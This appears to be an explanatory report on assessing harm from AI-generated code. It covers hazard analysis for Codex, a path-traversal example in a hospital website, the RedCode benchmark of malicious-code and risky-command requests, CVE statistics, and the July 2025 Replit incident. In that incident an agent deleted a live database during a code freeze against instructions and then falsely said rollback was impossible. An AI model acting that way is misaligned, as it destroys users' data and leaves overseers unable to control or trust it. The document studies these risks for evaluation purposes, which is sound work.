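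Testing can partly check that last assumption. Verina and VeriContest both supply wrong outputs that a good specification must reject. But such tests miss some defects. According to Sosso and colleagues, automatic tests in an earlier study flagged 18 of CLEVER's specifications as defective, while the agents found 80 by comparing specifications and reading the task descriptions.

Someone who knows what the program is for therefore still has to read the specification, but not the proof. This is often less work than reviewing the code. In Verina, the median specification is 4 lines long and the median program is 9, but the longest specification is 62 lines and the longest program is 38.

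## From a flaw in the code to harm in the world

A scan or a test gives the same result for `read_upload` wherever it runs, but the damage the function can do varies widely depending on which machine runs it, who can send it a file name, which files it can open there, and whether anyone checks the request first.

Suppose a company has 100 scripts, 50 of which have a path traversal flaw, but all of them run on laptops that no outsider can reach. Another company has 100 programs and only one such flaw, in the download page of its public website. The defect rates are 50% and 1%, yet the second company is far more likely to expose its customers' data. Benchmarks measure defect rates, but estimating harm also requires knowing how people use each program, which evaluators cannot determine from the code alone.

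### OpenAI's hazard analysis for Codex

Engineers who build safety-critical systems use *hazard analysis* for this purpose. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and they rate each one by how likely and how severe the harm is. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, adapted the method at OpenAI for the company's Codex model. Their version works like this:

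1. Assess what the model can do. This comes first because nobody can judge how likely a misuse or a mistake is without knowing the model's abilities.
2. List the hazards, going through the possible sources one by one.
3. Rate the severity of each hazard from 1 to 4 and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable).
4. Look up the combination in a table of decisions.
5. Choose controls, rate the hazard again, and decide how to check that the controls work.

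Severity 1 includes death and the loss of a whole system. Severity 2 includes harm that puts several people in hospital and serious errors that affect many people. Severity 3 includes an injury or a serious error that affects a few, and severity 4 means no lasting harm. The ratings lead to these decisions:

| Severity | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Management review |
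| 2 Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review |
| 3 Major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review | Management review |
| 4 Minor | Management review | Management review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Khlaaf and colleagues list hazards well beyond bugs. Under applications, they include vulnerable code, code that discriminates between groups of people, and help with building weapons. Under alignment, they include code that departs from what the user wanted, such as a function that looks right but does something else. A badly designed interface can also make programmers overconfident, as later experiments with coding assistants confirmed. The remaining sources of hazard are legal problems such as copied licensed code, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects such as lost jobs.

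Khlaaf and colleagues give an example in which a programmer uses an assistant to extend code that already contains a bug, and the assistant adds more defects. They rated this 2B, which means stop. They expected static analysis, further training of the model and better documentation to change the rating to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior managers. That may be optimistic, since scanners flagged few of the insecure programs in later tests. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much each control reduces risk.

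Several of the findings about capability are out of date. Codex struggled when four or more variables affected each other, failed every problem involving simultaneous processes, and could not plan a program made of several modules. Models now write complete web servers and repair projects with hundreds of thousands of lines.

The ratings depend on those findings. Khlaaf and colleagues gave a rating of 1E to the hazard that Codex might help someone build an aerospace or weapons system, because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. That reason for the E no longer holds, although current models may still be unable to help much with such a system. Khlaaf and colleagues also expect controls that limit how fast people can use the model to lower the rating to 3E, which is odd because slower access would not make a weapon less deadly.

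### The same function in a script and in a hospital

The method gives very different answers for two copies of `read_upload`, one in a script that a programmer uses at home and the other on a hospital's public website, where it lets patients download documents. The ratings here are one reasonable choice.

| | Private script | Hospital website |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The owner's laptop | A server on the internet |
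| Who can send a file name | The owner | Any visitor |
| What it can open | Files the owner can open anyway | Possibly the patient database's password |
| Who checks the request | The owner, who types it | Nobody |
| Rating | 4E | 2B |
| Decision | Accept | Stop |

The severity rating for the hospital is debatable, because the categories fit leaked medical records badly. Khlaaf and colleagues put "direct harm" in category 1 and define it to include emotional injury and violations of people's rights. A strict reader could therefore rate the leak 1B, but the decision would be the same.

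There is good evidence that the probability of attack is high. OpenEMR is free software for managing patient records, whose users treat an estimated 200 million patients. On 8 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in it and set up deliberately vulnerable copies as decoys in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. VulnCheck had recorded 1,053 attacks by 27 November, of which 416 exploited flaws that let an attacker read, and in most cases also write, files of their choice.

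The attackers most often targeted the file with the database password, followed by `/etc/passwd`, the usual proof that such an attack works. One of them stole the password and planted a file on the server in under four minutes. The servers were decoys, so no patient lost any data, and nobody has shown that a model wrote the faulty code. The attackers also worked from a published list of flaws. They would have no such list for one hospital's own download page, but they could try `../` on it with a single request.

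Checking where the path leads would lower the probability of this attack. Running the function under an account that can open only files in the upload folder would lower the severity, because an attacker who got past the check still couldn't open any other files. Someone who tested only the function would not know about the account's restrictions.

Missing authorization is also a problem for the hospital, since even the repaired `read_upload` would return any patient's scans to any visitor who knows the file's name. The owner of the private script wants unrestricted access.

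### When the user asks for something harmful

The flaw in `read_upload` is an accident, since the user wanted a safe function. A model can also write harmful code because somebody asks for it, and this hazard needs a different measurement. In ordinary testing a working program is a success, but it is the worst result when the request was for malicious software.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes 160 requests for malicious functions in eight categories. Each looks like a HumanEval task, with a function's first line and a description. The researchers recorded whether the model refused, had GPT-4 judge whether the code did everything the request described, and submitted the code to commercial antivirus programs. GPT-4o refused 19.4% of the requests and Claude Opus 98.9%. Many of the models had refused such requests in earlier tests, but those were written in plain English.

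Models refused less often when they worked as agents that could run and revise their code. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%. These models are all old now, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but because the setup affected refusals, there is good reason to test a model in the setup people will use.

The antivirus programs flagged at most 5.6% of any model's answers, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the code was much less dangerous than real malware. This is weak evidence, because antivirus programs are best at recognising known malware. Refusal rates can also mislead. A model that refused every request would score 100%, just as a scanner would find no flaws in a function containing only `pass`. But the model would be useless to people who need similar code to test their own defences. Evaluators therefore also need legitimate requests that resemble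 the harmful ones.

### When the agent runs the command itself

An agent can do damage before it delivers any program, by running a command that deletes files or installing an invented package that an attacker has registered. The other part of *RedCode* tests this with 4,050 requests in 25 risky scenarios, such as deleting a system file. Each request runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. A script then inspects the container, for instance by listing a folder to see whether the file is gone, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

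Agents refused more often when the command would obviously harm the operating system or its files than when the code only had a security flaw. They refused less often when the request was in ordinary language than when it was in code. The agent framework with the best results, OpenCodeInterpreter, had restrictions built into its software. Adding safety instructions to the prompt still left the attacks' success rate high.

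Some of these scenarios are debatable. In one, a user asks the agent to run code that lacks a default case (an instruction for when none of the listed conditions applies), which few programmers would want it to refuse. Every scenario begins with a user asking for the risky action, so the results don't show how often an agent does damage that nobody requested.

### The deletion of a live database

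The investor Jason Lemkin encountered that problem in July 2025 while building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. According to a press account in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts, and then told it to freeze the code. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them.

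On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during the freeze. Dhaka Stream reported that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

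The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated. That statement is poor evidence of the cause, because the model that generated it had just been wrong about the rollback. The posts by Lemkin and Masad show that the agent had permission to delete live data. The freeze was evidently an instruction in a conversation, since nothing blocked the command.

Replit responded by separating its development and live databases, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025). Even if the agent follows instructions no better than before, separate databases make a mistaken deletion less harmful, because it destroys only a test copy, and the planning mode makes a deletion less likely.

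Severity 4 seems fair because Lemkin recovered his data. Without a working rollback, the incident would have been at least as severe as 3. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often agents delete data like this. Tests of the finished app would have missed the hazard because the agent, not the app's code, deleted the data. A suitable test would give the agent a harmless task, a copy of a live database and an order to change nothing, then compare the database before and after.

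### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI tools

There is some field data on flawed code. Published vulnerabilities in widely used software usually receive a CVE number, from the public list Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for CVEs that originate in AI-written code. According to AppSec Labs, the Radar traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them and searches that change for signs of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a co-author line.

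By 24 March 2026 the radar had scanned 46,831 security advisories and found 78 such CVEs, 43 of them of high or critical severity. One, in the AI agent program OpenClaw, resembles the flaw in `read_upload`. OpenClaw put an untrusted identifier directly into a file path, so an attacker could write files outside the intended folder.

The 78 cases are 0.17% of the advisories, but that is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which the radar needs to find the faulty lines. Many programmers also remove the signs of AI use. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and says the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written. OpenClaw alone had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm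 AI's role in only about 20. The radar may also overcount, since its recent entries list GPT-5.4 as their verifier and so depend on a model's judgment.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The rise could mean that AI-written code was getting worse, that there was more of it, that more people were looking for flaws, or that more tools were labeling the code they wrote.

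Turning the count into a rate requires knowing how much code AI writes, and estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. *LLMVul* (2026) searched 321,000 changes to software projects for explicit signs of AI use and found them in 7,018, or about 2%. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a detector that judges the code itself and classified 25% to 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the programming language.

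The higher estimate is not reliable. In a test on equal numbers of human and AI files, the detector recognised 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI were AI-written. It therefore mislabelled about 29% of the human files. At that error rate, we would expect it to label about 29% of files in real projects as AI-written even if people had written them all, yet it labelled only 25.4% of Java files and 27.3% of C files that way. The human files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so the error rate for modern code may differ. Wang and colleagues also conclude that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities they studied, but that figure comes from the same detector.

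### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

Most published vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* also gives 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

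A fall in the share of published vulnerabilities that are exploited does not necessarily mean less danger. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the numbers of published and exploited vulnerabilities, deliberately does not calculate this share. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published vulnerabilities without any change in what attackers do. The number of vulnerabilities recorded as exploited also depends on who is monitoring attacks. VulnCheck saw attacks on eight OpenEMR vulnerabilities, none of which was in the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

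The 1.4% is also a share of vulnerabilities, and attackers can use a single one against thousands of systems. The figure is unlikely to cover the hospital's download page, because a flaw in one organisation's own website rarely gets a CVE number. Much of the software people build with AI for their own use is probably missing for the same reason.

VulnCheck reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities (1.3%) that people found with the help of AI. The figure counts these flaws regardless of who or what wrote the code, so it doesn't measure how often attackers exploit flaws in AI-generated code.

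In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends deciding what to repair first by looking beyond severity scores to known attacks, the exposure of the affected system and the effect on the business. Much the same considerations distinguished the hospital from the private script.

### The missing comparison with human code

None of this shows whether AI-written code does more harm than human-written code. A fair comparison would need code of known authorship from similar projects, with similar review and similar exposure to attackers. Researchers would have to follow both kinds of code for the same length of time and count the attacks and their consequences as well as the flaws.

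That comparison does not exist. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined the field's datasets and found none that records, in a usable form, whether a person or a model wrote each sample. Inferring authorship from indirect signs is risky. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that a project can contain a settings file for a coding agent even if the agent did not write the code in question.

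The available studies address narrower questions. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 files with signs of AI authorship, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Rates were highest in Python. There is no matching figure for human-written files. Xia and Miller compared AI and human code, but they counted bug fixes and scanner alerts, not attacks.

Attacks are rare, so researchers would need many more cases even if every label were correct. If attackers exploit 1.4% of vulnerabilities, the expected number of exploited cases among the radar's 78 is about one. If attackers exploited AI-written vulnerabilities twice as often as human-written ones, researchers would need roughly 1,600 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

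Coding tools could make such studies possible by attaching a signature to the code they write. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies that run the models would have to cooperate, and that signatures would not help with existing code or code that people copy from one platform to another.
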